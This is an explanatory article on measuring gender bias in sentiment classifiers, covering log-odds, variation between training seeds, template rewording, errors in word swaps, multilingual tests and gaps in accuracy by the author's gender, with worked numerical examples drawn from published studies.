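Many classifiers give clear reviews a probability very close to 0 or 1. At these extremes, even a strong preference for one gender barely changes the score. The cause is the sigmoid function, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Testers can undo its effect by converting the probability p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This recovers the sum that the classifier had before it applied the sigmoid. Take the word-count model in which "actress" has a weight of 0.2 and "actor" a weight of 0. Swapping the words always changes the sum by 0.2, but the effect on the probability depends on the rest of the review:

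| Score with "actor" | Score with "actress" | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | 0.5498 | −0.0498 | −0.2 |
| 0.9000 | 0.9166 | −0.0166 | −0.2 |
| 0.9900 | 0.9918 | −0.0018 | −0.2 |
| 0.9990 | 0.9992 | −0.0002 | −0.2 |

For small changes, the difference in probability is about p(1 − p) times the difference in log-odds, which complicates comparisons between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers give "actress" the same weight, but one scores most reviews at about 0.1 or 0.9 and the other at about 0.01 or 0.99. The second classifier's mean polarity difference will be about nine times smaller. Training a model for longer could therefore reduce the measured bias simply by moving the scores closer to 0 and 1.

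Other studies of language models have met the same problem. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), which studies how Llama-2 handles conflicting instructions, uses log-odds because probabilities are too insensitive near 0 and 1. A rise from 99% to 99.9999% looks negligible, but the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 13.8. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements by language models, the probability of the answer "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of test cases, so changes in probability were too small to be useful. The study instead takes the logarithm of the total probability of "acceptable" and "yes" and subtracts the logarithm of the total probability of "unacceptable" and "no", including capitalised forms. The same calculation would work for a language model that answers "positive" or "negative".

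With three classes, a polarity score based only on the probability of "positive" can fail to show a difference. Azure gave "My aunt is in an earthquake" a probability of 0.85 for "negative" and the version with "uncle" 0.67. Both sentences got 0.00 for "positive", with the rest going to "neutral". The positive-only score would therefore be the same for both, but the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative" would be 0.18 higher for the uncle.

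Log-odds can also make a small difference look large. Scores of 0.0001 and 0.0002 differ by 0.69 in log-odds, more than three times the effect of "actress" in the table, but hardly any application would treat the two texts differently. Log-odds are more useful for comparing what two classifiers have learned, and probabilities are more useful for estimating the effect on labels.

### Variation between training runs

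A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the starting values of its parameters and the order in which it processes the examples. Two classifiers trained on the same data with different seeds are usually about equally accurate, but they can differ considerably in bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that their sentiment classifiers' bias on the template sentences varied substantially from seed to seed, while performance on ordinary reviews remained stable. They therefore trained each model five times and combined the five versions' votes on every label. The result is steadier, but it describes the combined classifier, and a single version could be more or less biased.

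The best-documented case concerns coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) rather than sentiment classification. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pre-training of BERT 25 times with different seeds. They used each model in a coreference system and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Their bias score was the correlation between the system's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and that occupation's actual gender balance in the United States. Accuracy hardly varied, at 62.6% with a margin of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Because they trained five coreference systems on top of each pre-trained model, they could establish that a large part of the variation came from the pre-training seed.

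*Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found that bias scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60 between pre-training runs with different random seeds. Someone who tested a single run could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a particular profession.

It is less clear whether the models themselves differ this much or the tests are unreliable. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined ten training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that scores on gender-bias tests varied widely between seeds. They suspect that small test sets and badly constructed items caused this variation, rather than real differences in bias. That explanation is plausible, at least in part, for Sellam and colleagues' results on 60 occupations too. All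 25 of their models were tested on the same sentences, so the models did behave differently on those sentences, but they might differ less on a larger and more varied set.

The order of the training examples seems to matter. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues, 2023) identified it as the main source of variation in measures that compare a model's performance between groups. Predictions for under-represented groups were especially unstable during training. Changing the order for one pass through the data was enough to shift accuracy between groups, with a negligible effect on overall performance. The study compared groups, so its finding may not fully apply to counterfactual pairs.

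More test sentences cannot solve this problem. Suppose a developer trains a classifier five times and measures mean polarity differences of +0.006, +0.003, +0.001, −0.001 and −0.004, each over 25,000 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.02. All five differences are highly significant (even the smallest has an absolute t of about 8), but the classifiers don't all favour the same gender. The average difference is +0.001, and a 95% confidence interval that reflects the variation between runs extends from about −0.004 to +0.006. The developer therefore knows very little about the bias the training method will produce next time, despite having measured each classifier's bias quite precisely. Similarly, the 2018 competition's results describe 219 particular systems, and another run of the same code might have put some of them in a different column of the table.

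Averaging bias scores over several fine-tuning runs helps reduce the effect of the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases (errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people) in language models fine-tuned with three different seeds. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one, but the averages over the seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned model.

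### How many texts and runs are enough?

*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) calculates how many examples a tester needs to establish a difference in accuracy. If a coreference system is five percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on others, the tester needs at least 11,903 examples to call it biased with 95% confidence. The largest suitable dataset at the time had 3,160 examples, enough to establish only a gap of 9.75 points or more. The required number is so high partly because Ethayarajh assumes the greatest possible variance and uses a bound that holds for any distribution of errors.

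Testing with counterfactual pairs takes far fewer texts, because the differences within pairs vary much less. If their standard deviation is 0.05, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a mean polarity difference of 0.01 at the usual 5% level. The number of pairs required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 0.002 takes about 4,900. Finding enough real posts to make that many pairs would mean searching about 360,000, at the rate in Yeganegi and colleagues' collection, where 137 of 10,053 posts contained a gendered word.

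Testers also need enough training runs to draw conclusions about a training method. Sellam and colleagues propose a bootstrap that redraws both the seeds and the test examples, so that the confidence interval includes both kinds of uncertainty. They used it to compare two ways of pre-training on gender-balanced text, which differed by about 0.06 in bias correlation. When they redrew only the seeds, the p-value was 0.005, which looks like strong evidence of a difference. When they redrew only the examples, it was 0.053, and when they redrew both, it was 0.132, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

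In the five-classifier example, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.004. Detecting an average bias of 0.002 with 80% probability would take about 30 runs. That is feasible for fine-tuning, but repeatedly fine-tuning one pre-trained model doesn't measure the variation from pre-training. Sellam and colleagues' pre-training runs each took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They published all 25 models so that other researchers could study this variation without repeating the pre-training.

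## Does the result depend on the words and sentences used in the test?

Using more pairs and more training runs makes a measurement more precise, but other words or sentence frames might still give a different result. In one experiment on a sentiment classifier, about a third of small rewordings changed the outcome of the significance test, although only one in forty reversed the direction of the bias. Swapping words also produces errors, and many paired words differ in more than gender.

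### The assumption behind the swap

The test attributes the whole difference between two scores to gender, on the assumption that the swap changes nothing else. When the swap does alter something else, the measured difference has two parts:

measured difference = effect of gender + effect of everything else the swap changed

Averaging over many pairs removes the second part only if that part raises the difference in some pairs as much as it lowers it in others. If it mostly shifts the difference in one direction, adding more pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error.

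*Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how systems resolve pronouns, rejects a gender-swapped sentence if it contradicts common knowledge, for instance by changing the gender of a historical figure, or if the swap changes the meaning so much that the correct answer is different or unclear. Both problems also occur in sentiment tests.

Testers also assume that their sentences represent similar sentences. If a classifier scores "The conversation with my dad was irritating" 0.01 higher than the same sentence with "my mom", they expect roughly the same gap for "My exchange with my dad was irritating".

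### Rewording the templates

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, checked this expectation on four tasks. They manually reworded templates from earlier studies by changing the tense, switching between active and passive, adding punctuation, using synonyms or inserting phrases that didn't change the main content. A small group of language technology experts then voted on which rewordings to keep. All the tests used the base version of RoBERTa.

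For sentiment, they used the seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus that contain an emotion word, and 40 rewordings of them. "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation", for example, and some rewordings only added an exclamation mark. They ran a paired t-test on each template separately:

| Result with the original template | Rewordings | Male versions higher | Female versions higher | No significant difference |
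|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male versions higher (6 templates) | 35 | 25 | 1 | 9 |
| No significant difference (1 template) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 40 rewordings gave a different result from their original. Agreement varied by template. All six rewordings of "[Person] told us all about the recent [emotion] events" agreed with the original, but only three of the six rewordings of "The conversation with [person] was [emotion]" did.

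This is weaker evidence of instability than it first appears. Twelve of the thirteen changes were between a significant and a non-significant result, which can happen when the mean barely moves. Each template in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's design gives 220 pairs, enough for a mean of 0.14 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level but not one of 0.13. Some rewordings also changed the meaning a little: a person who "is managing" a terrible situation seems to be coping better than one who "found herself" in it. The direction of this classifier's bias was fairly stable, since 28 of the 29 rewordings with a significant difference favoured men, but a tester who used only one template could easily have missed the bias.

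The study's abstract reports larger changes in measured bias, from an 81% fall to a 162% rise, but neither figure concerns sentiment. The fall comes from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor bought a bagel" doesn't reveal whether a man or a woman bought it, so the right answer is "neutral". After rewording, the gap between male and female words in the average probability of "neutral" shrank from 0.037 to 0.007 and changed direction. The rise comes from a task in which the model fills in a missing word. With the original template, "[Target] is [attribute]", 21% of negative traits had a stronger link to male words than to female ones, and the average over four rewordings was 55%. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 71%, while "can be described as" lowered it to 3%. Both tasks had only one original template, so its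 quirks weren't averaged out with those of others. On the fourth task, detecting toxic comments, one measure of bias rose by 127% and another fell by 25%.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, tested whether such changes affect comparisons between models, using pronoun resolution and inference rather than sentiment. In the inference test, changing "bought" to "did not buy" cut one model's bias score from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank relative to RoBERTa. In the pronoun test, adding a clause or an adjective reversed the order of two other models. They also drew 100 random subsets, each with a tenth of the occupation words, and the scores of three of the inference models overlapped so much that their order varied from subset to subset.

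Selvam and colleagues think such tests pick up weaknesses unrelated to gender. For instance, a model that usually links "she" to the nearest person will seem to follow a stereotype in some sentences and not in others. The same change to the test raised the measured bias of some models and lowered it for others, so no single correction would work for all of them. A sentiment classifier could have similar quirks, such as giving more weight to a word for a person at the start of a sentence.

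One remedy is to treat templates, like training runs, as a source of uncertainty. Suppose seven templates with 220 pairs each give mean polarity differences of +0.012, +0.011, +0.009, +0.008, +0.004, +0.002 and −0.003. The overall mean is about +0.006. If the standard deviation over all 1,540 pairs is 0.05, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about +0.004 to +0.009. An interval based on the variation between the seven templates is twice as wide, from about +0.001 to +0.011, and is a better guide to how an eighth template might change the mean.

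### Errors of substitution

Using real texts avoids the dependence on a few sentence frames, but a program has to edit them, and it makes mistakes. In the film review that Anand published, the program twice wrote "his" instead of "him". The male version says "couldn't spot his either", and it changes "seems to have been written just for her" to "just for his". The program also left names unchanged, so the female version praises the actor Matt Moore as a "strapping island lass", and the male version uses male pronouns for the film's star, Mary Pickford.

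A fixed list of word pairs cannot always replace "her" correctly, because the right replacement is sometimes "his" and sometimes "him". "Her" is also one of the most common gendered words, with 31,303 occurrences in Jentzsch and Turan's test reviews. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) describes an existing solution, in which a program first labels each word's part of speech so that it can turn "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him".

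Nearly all the mistakes with "her" end up in the male versions, so they don't cancel out. In the other direction, "him" always becomes "her", which is correct, and "his" is changed incorrectly only in the rare cases that need "hers". If a classifier gave slightly lower scores to ungrammatical text, these mistakes would lower the male versions' scores and shift the mean polarity difference towards favouring women.

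*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a manual check of 500 sentences from a dictionary-based swap, which gives a rough idea of how common errors are. Twenty-two (4.4%) were wrong, mostly because a name and a pronoun no longer matched. That rate may be tolerable for single sentences, but film reviews are longer. If errors occurred independently at this rate, about 36% of ten-sentence reviews would contain at least one.

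A tester can leave a gendered word unchanged when it refers to a named person, which avoids calling Elizabeth a king. This preserves the grammar but removes many of the references to people that the test is about. Alternatively, the tester can swap the names as well, which requires a list of name pairs.

### Words and names that differ in more than gender

Even a grammatical swap can change more than gender. In compiling their longest list, Jentzsch and Turan met four difficulties:

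- Some words have several possible partners. "Lady" could correspond to "gentleman" or "lord", and they chose the likelier partner or picked one at random.
- Some have no good partner. They paired "guy" with "gal" and "feminism" with the rare word "masculism".
- Some female words have a male counterpart that people use for everyone. They changed "lesbian" to "gay" but never "gay" to "lesbian".
- Some words have other meanings, as "miss" does. They went by the more frequent meaning or left the word out.

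The second difficulty affects a lot of text, because "guy" and "guys" occur 13,932 times in the reviews, about four times as often as "woman". "Gal" and "gals" occur only 251 times, so replacing "guy" with "gal" swaps an everyday word for an unusual and rather old-fashioned one. A classifier is trained on few examples of "gal", and those may come from a particular kind of review. "Guys" can also address a mixed group, in which case it doesn't indicate gender.

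The list also contains ambiguous words, such as "god" (5,324 occurrences), "count" (932) and "giant" (725). Reviewers often use "god" as an exclamation, and if the program replaces it with "goddess", "oh my god, what a mess" becomes an unnatural sentence. Because of problems like this, Jentzsch and Turan also used their list of 17 pairs.

First names can all fill the same slot in a sentence, which seems to avoid these difficulties, but they also carry information about age, class and ethnicity. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, object to test pairs such as "Julius" and "Tom", which are supposed to represent two racial groups, because nobody had checked whether the names were comparable or reliably signalled the groups. A gender test might pair a name typical of retired women with one typical of teenage boys, and the classifier might respond to the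 age difference.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues matched male and female names systematically, though for training data rather than tests. They used United States records of first names since 1879 and paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender by how common and how gender-specific they were. Matching on frequency alone could pair "John" with "Taylor", which many women and men share, and matching on gender-specificity alone could pair "James" with the much rarer "Sybil". They used a separate program to recognise when words such as "Rose" and "Mark" were names. Their matching doesn't account for age, class or ethnicity, and two names with the same total count could have been popular a century apart. Averaging over many names, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did, reduces the influence of any single name, but it doesn't help if all the male names on a list sound older than the female ones.

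### When the two versions should get different scores

Swapping the gendered words in a text sometimes changes its sentiment. "At last, a western with a heroine who can shoot" is praise, but with "hero" the sentence makes little sense except as sarcasm. A good classifier might well score the "hero" version lower, and a difference of zero for such a pair would be a mistake.

Garg and colleagues, who called such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, limited their effect on tests of toxicity classifiers in two ways. First, they analysed non-toxic comments separately and concentrated on those, reasoning that swapping a group's name seldom makes a harmless comment toxic, whereas an insult may depend on its target. Second, they used simple templates in which the other words determine whether the sentence is toxic. Templates also work for sentiment, since "My aunt feels devastated" is as negative as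 "My uncle feels devastated". The first method is harder to adapt, because both praise and criticism can depend on gender. Someone testing with real reviews would have to read a sample of pairs and estimate how many are asymmetric.

Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores for asymmetric pairs, in which changing the gender should change the score, can harm the more vulnerable group. If a remark is demeaning only when it is about a woman, a classifier that must give both versions the same score will either miss the insult or wrongly flag the version about a man.

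### Other languages and other genders

In many languages, gender also changes words that don't refer to people. In Spanish, "he is angry" is "él está enfadado" and "she is angry" is "ella está enfadada", so the emotion word changes along with the pronoun. If one form is rarer in the training data, the classifier may have learned a less reliable weight for it. The resulting gap in scores would still affect men and women differently, but it would come from a shortage of examples rather than a stereotype.

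*Bias Beyond English* adapted Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates to German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese with the help of native speakers. The German templates needed gender agreement and case endings. The Spanish ones needed agreement and the right verb, because some emotions are idiomatic only with "to be" and others only with "to have". The Japanese ones had to distinguish active from passive forms, and the Chinese ones needed no special treatment. The speakers often altered a template to make it sound natural. Developing the method took about a week and translation took around four hours per language, so saving time is hardly a reason to rely on automatic translation.

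The test set for each language, including English, has between 2,880 and 4,928 gender pairs. The study found less bias in English classifiers than in the others, but the sets differ in their person words and grammatical variants as well as in language, so some of that gap could come from the test sentences. Citing Seshadri and colleagues, the study recommends that later studies use several paraphrases of each template. Each translator came from a single country, so the Spanish sentences may not represent Latin American usage.

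Nearly all of these tests cover only two genders, which Jentzsch and Turan call a major limitation. They argue that gender-neutral language was not yet established enough to use in training models, and that a two-way comparison is still worthwhile because it relates to real discrimination. A tester could add a third version with "they", but this would often change the verb ("she is", "they are") and could make one person sound like several. The tester would also need a separate mean polarity difference for each pair of genders.

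### Better test sentences

Seshadri and colleagues recommend hand-written test sets where suitable ones exist, and larger and more varied collections of templates otherwise. Hand-written sets have faults of their own. Blodgett and colleagues examined four widely used sets of paired sentences, none of them designed for sentiment classifiers. They labelled 100 pairs from each of three sets and all 120 templates of the fourth. The share without any of the faults they looked for was:

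| Test set | Who wrote the sentences | Pairs without faults |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | paid online workers | 0% to 6%, depending on the format |
| CrowS-Pairs | paid online workers | 3% |
| WinoBias | researchers | 22% to 38%, depending on the type |
| Winogender | researchers | 58% |

Some faults were simple, such as spelling mistakes or two changes in one pair ("He is Asian and nerdy" against "She is white and outgoing"). Forgiving these would raise the share of acceptable pairs in CrowS-Pairs only from 3% to 7%. Other faults were harder to repair. "Vince was rich so he had very little money" contradicts itself, and some sentences were too awkward for anyone to write. Many of the faults concern what counts as a stereotype, which matters less for a sentiment test. Still, the sets with the freest writing had the most faults. Templates make it easy to change one thing at a time, but they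 cover little of the language.

*BTC-SAM* uses a large language model to write test sentences and their gender-swapped versions, aiming for both control and variety. The model first lists concepts stereotypically associated with each gender, such as "leader" and "homemaker", and then writes sentences about them. The researchers also prompt it for new vocabulary, sentence structures and topics. The sentences average 22 words, compared with seven in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The researchers tested 14 popular sentiment classifiers and counted a test case as a failure if its versions received different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart. For gender, 5.8% of the combinations of test case and classifier failed, compared with 4.7% for the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 13.4% for CrowS-Pairs.

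*BTC-SAM* treats a higher failure rate as a sign of a better test set. That is doubtful, because sentence pairs that differ in two ways are also more likely to get different scores, and CrowS-Pairs has many such pairs. The small advantage over the Equity Evaluation Corpus suggests that longer and more varied sentences don't reveal much more gender bias of this size.

Rewording uncovered some new failures. One classifier treated "He immersed himself in coding" and its female counterpart alike, but treated the versions beginning "Immersed in coding, he" and "Immersed in coding, she" differently. Across the seven kinds of bias the researchers tested, including race and religion, 873 test cases with changed sentence structure revealed an average of about eight failures per classifier that the original sentences had missed. The 3,575 cases with changed vocabulary revealed about 51, though half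 of the vocabulary changes deliberately reversed the sentiment.

The generated sentences still needed checking. Automatic filters removed 17.6% of the test cases, often because the two versions were identical, and two of the researchers removed another 635 by hand. By default, the model wrote positive sentences 78% to 93% of the time, so the researchers had to ask for negative ones. It also changed details that should have stayed the same. When it rewrote a sentence about a young Christian athlete preparing for a basketball tournament, it had the Jewish athlete training for the Maccabiah Games and the Muslim athlete training for a tournament in kabaddi, a South Asian contact sport. A classifier that scored these three sentences differently might be reacting to the sport rather than the religion.

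## Which kinds of gender bias does the measure miss?

A mean polarity difference of zero means only that swapping the listed words doesn't shift the scores on average. A classifier with a difference of zero can still misread men's posts more often than women's, favour men in one kind of text and women in another, or give lower scores to topics associated with one gender. Unequal accuracy is the best documented of these problems. In a study of 1.7 million posts, every classifier made more errors on posts by men.

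### Accuracy by the author's gender

The measure largely misses gaps in accuracy between male and female authors. If a post has no gendered words, its two versions are identical, so the gap doesn't show up. Posts with gendered words don't help much either, because the swap changes the person mentioned, not the author's way of writing. A man who writes "wife left, it is what it is" sounds resigned rather than sad, and would sound just as resigned with "husband" in place of "wife".

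To measure such a gap, a tester needs texts by writers of known gender and a reliable label for each text. Of the 22 published bias measures that Czarnowska and colleagues classify, 16 compare groups of texts instead of versions of one text, and almost all of those 16 require correct labels. The comparison can mislead because men and women may write different kinds of texts. If strong opinions are easier to recognise than mixed ones, and women give more top ratings, a classifier will seem more accurate on women's texts.

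Thelwall avoided this problem by using equal numbers of TripAdvisor reviews at each of five ratings, with at most one review per person. UK residents wrote the reviews, which covered hotels and restaurants in England. Thelwall inferred each reviewer's gender from their first name and kept only names that were at least 90% male or 90% female in the 1990 US census. This excluded about 70% of the reviews. A linear model then predicted the rating from words and short phrases.

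Trained on 4,000 reviews of three-star hotels by both genders, the model made predictions that correlated with the real ratings at about 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.76 for men's. This small gap appeared for three-star hotels, four-star hotels, all hotels together and restaurants, in samples of 1,000 to 8,000 reviews. Within each sample, Thelwall trained the model separately on men's reviews, women's reviews and a mixture. With one slight exception, the worst result for women's reviews was better than the best for men's.

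For a fixed number of training reviews, models tended to classify each gender's reviews most accurately when trained only on reviews by that gender, though not in the largest samples. But 1,000 reviews by one gender were always less useful than 2,000 by both. Thelwall therefore advises against separate models for men and women unless a developer has more training data than the system can handle.

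The model is unlikely to have done worse on men because they were rare in its training data, a common cause of such gaps in classifiers. It predicted women's ratings better even when it had learned only from men. In *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, a companion study that used a classifier based on word lists, Thelwall (2018) concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because men express it less explicitly.

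The gap in accuracy may not exist everywhere. In *Gender and sentiment, critics and authors*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2020) trained word-count models on Norwegian book reviews and found no considerable difference in accuracy between male and female critics. They started with only about 4,000 reviews and split them into four groups, so they could easily have missed a gap as small as Thelwall's. Professional critics may also state their verdicts more clearly than hotel guests do. Thelwall's own results come from one website and one country, and selecting users by first name probably favours older ones, since younger users may prefer pseudonyms.

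### Posts labelled by their authors

Reviewers choose their own star ratings, but most sentiment datasets rely on other people to label the texts. If those people misjudge men's posts, a classifier that repeats their mistakes will look accurate. Smirnov and colleagues avoided this problem by using data from TalkLife, a platform where users share their emotional experiences and tag each post with their mood. They selected 16 of the 64 mood tags, such as "lonely" and "excited", and grouped them into five emotions and then into positive and negative sentiment. This left 1,711,514 English posts by 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female.

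The researchers registered their analysis plan and significance thresholds in advance, so they could not pick whichever comparisons gave the clearest result. Earlier research had found that machine learning often works less well on women's data, which many training sets underrepresent, but also that women tend to express emotion more openly, which could make their emotions easier to detect.

The study distinguishes two kinds of error. A valence error is a positive label for a post with a negative mood tag, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral label for a post with either kind of tag. The rate for each kind excludes posts with the other kind of error. If a classifier labels 30 of 90 sad posts negative, 30 positive and 30 neutral, its valence error rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. Its salience error rate is also 50%, and its total error rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%.

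The registered analysis covered nine classifiers, six of them pre-trained encoders and three based on word lists. The results for valence errors were:

| Level of analysis | Combinations with a classifier | Significantly more errors for men | Significantly more errors for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (2) | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Emotion (5) | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| Mood tag (16) | 144 | 115 | 0 |

The gap was larger for salience errors, although some classifiers cannot make these errors because they have no neutral label. Nine large language models also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. The researchers had not included these models in their registered plan and treat this result as exploratory.

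The pattern also holds within single moods, so it cannot arise merely because men post more often in moods that are hard to detect. The significance tests are less reliable than they look because they treat posts as independent, although each user contributed nearly twelve on average. The 144 combinations aren't separate confirmations either, since all nine classifiers classified the same posts. The stronger evidence is that such different methods give results in the same direction.

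Human readers had the same difficulty in another dataset, which contains 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events. Five people read each description with the emotion word removed and chose the author's emotion from a list of seven. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% for female authors. Using the majority answer for each description, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047).

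Smirnov and colleagues suspected that human mistakes enter classifiers through the training labels, but the study doesn't settle the cause. Such mistakes may contribute, though Thelwall's model learned from the writers' own ratings and still did worse on men's texts. Men's texts may contain fewer clues, so that people and programs make similar mistakes independently. Or men may choose their mood tags less carefully, in which case even a perfect classifier would seem to make more errors on their posts.

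It is also limited to English, two genders and a platform for talking about feelings. The language models had between 8 and 30 billion parameters and all received the same prompt. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran every model on their own computers, so they did not test the large commercial ones.

### The effect on comparisons between groups

Unequal accuracy can make two groups seem to differ in mood when they don't. Smirnov and colleagues measure this with the bias attribution factor:

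bias attribution factor = (1 − e) / (1 − e − d) − 1

Here e is the classifier's error rate for women and d is how much higher the rate is for men. Suppose e is 0.30, d is 0.05, and 20% of the posts are sad in both an all-female and an all-male group. The classifier finds 70% of the women's sad posts and 65% of the men's, so it reports 14% sad posts for the women and 13% for the men. The factor is 0.70/0.65 − 1, or about 0.077, so the women appear to write 7.7% more sad posts than the men when the true rates are equal. The same d produces a larger factor when the classifier misses most sad posts. If e were 0.70, the factor would be 0.30/0.25 − 1, or 20%.

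In the TalkLife data, the factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood, with a maximum of about 50%. Averaged over the classifiers, it was highest for "excited" (23.7%), "furious" (16.6%) and "lonely" (15.5%), and lowest for "angry" (5.3%), "frustrated" (4.1%) and "annoyed" (3.8%).

These figures are for the extreme case, where one sample is all women and the other all men. In the example, if the share of women in a sample rose from 40% to 60%, the classifier would find 68% of the sad posts instead of 67%, an apparent increase of 1.5%. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the classifier wrongly labelled 5% of all other posts as sad, it would label 18% of women's posts and 17% of men's as sad, and the apparent difference would fall from 7.7% to 5.9%.

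Large changes in public mood are therefore hard to explain by a change in the gender of authors. Smirnov and colleagues mention a 20% rise in anxiety in Spain around the election of a prime minister. The average factor for "anxious" is 12.4%, so with a typical classifier even a complete change from male to female authors would not account for that rise.

Direct comparisons of men and women are more vulnerable. Thelwall imagines a company that finds 50% of women's reviews of a product positive and 40% of men's, and concludes that women like it more. The classifier may only be better at detecting women's opinions. Thelwall suggests measuring accuracy separately for each gender and multiplying the men's results by a correction factor. In the example of the sad posts, 13% × 0.70/0.65 gives the correct 14%. The correction requires knowing the writers' genders and the error rates for that kind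 of text, and it is this accurate only if false alarms are rare.

### Biases that cancel between contexts

The mean polarity difference can also miss bias towards the people a text mentions if that bias favours women on some subjects and men on others, because the opposite effects can cancel out in the average. In Touileb and colleagues' data, the words linked to negative reviews suggest that male critics disliked crime novels by women and romantic or sentimental books by men. This finding about the reviews is tentative, because the researchers inspected the words by hand and did not test for significance, but a classifier trained on such reviews might learn the pattern.

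Suppose a classifier scores reviews of crime novels 0.04 lower when the author is a woman, and reviews of romances 0.04 lower when the author is a man. Subtracting the female version's score from the male version's gives +0.04 for crime and −0.04 for romance. The mean polarity difference is zero on a test set with equal numbers of both, but +0.024 if 80% of the reviews are of crime novels. A bookshop that specialises in crime fiction therefore couldn't rely on the zero from the balanced set.

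A linear word-count model cannot learn this pattern from "he" and "she" alone, because replacing one "she" with "he" changes its sum by the same amount in every review. An encoder can, because it represents each word in context. The tester could tell from the mean absolute difference of 0.04 that something was wrong, but would still have to calculate a separate mean for each genre to find out what. That requires guessing in advance which contexts matter and having enough pairs in each.

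In a test of racial and anti-immigrant bias, *Bias Beyond English* found that a German classifier often gave a sentence a lower label when it was about a minority, but sometimes gave it a higher one, so the differences partly cancelled out in the average. Similarly, in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's emotion tests, the systems with no significant gender difference had the largest differences within pairs.

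### Biases carried by style or topic

Texts can contain clues to the writer's gender other than the words in a term set, and a sentiment classifier can pick these up. Touileb and colleagues trained a word-count model to guess whether a critic was a man or a woman. It was right for 86% of the positive reviews and 69% of the negative ones, compared with 60% and 44% for always guessing "man". The model may have picked up on subjects or individual habits as much as a general male or female style, because 74% of the men's reviews were about male authors and only 199 critics wrote the whole collection.

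Removing the gendered words does not solve this problem. Garg and colleagues tested a method called blindness, which replaces every listed identity word with the same marker. The two versions of a text are then identical, so the mean polarity difference must be zero. But Garg and colleagues point out that the classifier may still discriminate through other words associated with the group. In their example, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", the building reveals the religion even if the first word is hidden.

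Suppose a film classifier has no weight for gendered words but a weight of −0.3 for "ballet". A review that would otherwise score 0.70 scores 0.63 if it mentions ballet once. If most ballet films have largely female casts, the lower scores go mostly to films with such casts, yet every counterfactual pair has a difference of zero. Occupation words could have a similar effect. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) found that large language models make stereotyped links between certain words or situations and emotions when they analyse sentiment. Such a link could become a gender bias if one gender writes about the situation more often than the other.

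A low weight for "ballet" isn't necessarily a bias, because reviewers may have liked those films less. To find out, a tester could compare reviews with the same star rating. If five-star reviews of films with female casts score lower than five-star reviews of films with male casts, the classifier is underrating the reviews of films with female casts. This test applies Thelwall's balanced design to the people mentioned in the reviews instead of the reviewers. It is less precise than a test with pairs, since the reviews differ in many other ways, but it can detect a bias that no word swap would show.

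### What a null result means

A single test set can establish a bias. If the difference is too consistent to be chance and doesn't come from faulty swaps, the classifier responds to gendered words in texts of that kind. A null result applies only to the words, texts and type of bias tested. *Bias Beyond English* therefore describes bias tests as having only "positive" predictive power. It warns that a developer could find no bias with the paper's test sentences and still harm people through a bias or in a kind of text that the sentences don't cover.

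Kiritchenko and Mohammad likewise say that their sentences cannot catch every inappropriate bias, and add that developers could deliberately get around any such test. Masking the listed words would be an easy way to do this. A developer can also get around the test unintentionally by training a classifier to ignore the same words that the test uses. To check for this, Garg and colleagues used 35 of their 47 single-word identity terms in training and kept the other 12 for testing.

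A null result can still be informative. If 25,000 pairs of film reviews give a mean polarity difference of 0.0001, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to +0.0007, a tester can reasonably rule out an average shift of 0.001 or more for those words in similar reviews. A non-significant result from 44 template sentences rules out much less. In either case, the tester would need to check separately whether the shift varies between contexts and whether accuracy varies by author.

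Evidence that a classifier is biased does not show that it harms anyone. Smirnov and colleagues worry about mental health services, where a classifier that misses men's distress might keep them from getting help. Suppose a platform alerts a moderator to every post that its classifier labels as negative. With the error rates in the earlier example, 35 of every 100 distressed posts by men would trigger no alert, compared with 30 of every 100 by women. Whether the men would be worse off depends on what moderators do with the alerts and whether they find the missed posts in other ways, such as through user reports. Smirnov and colleagues did not study such a service. To show harm, researchers would need data from the service, such as how often men and women in similar distress received a reply.

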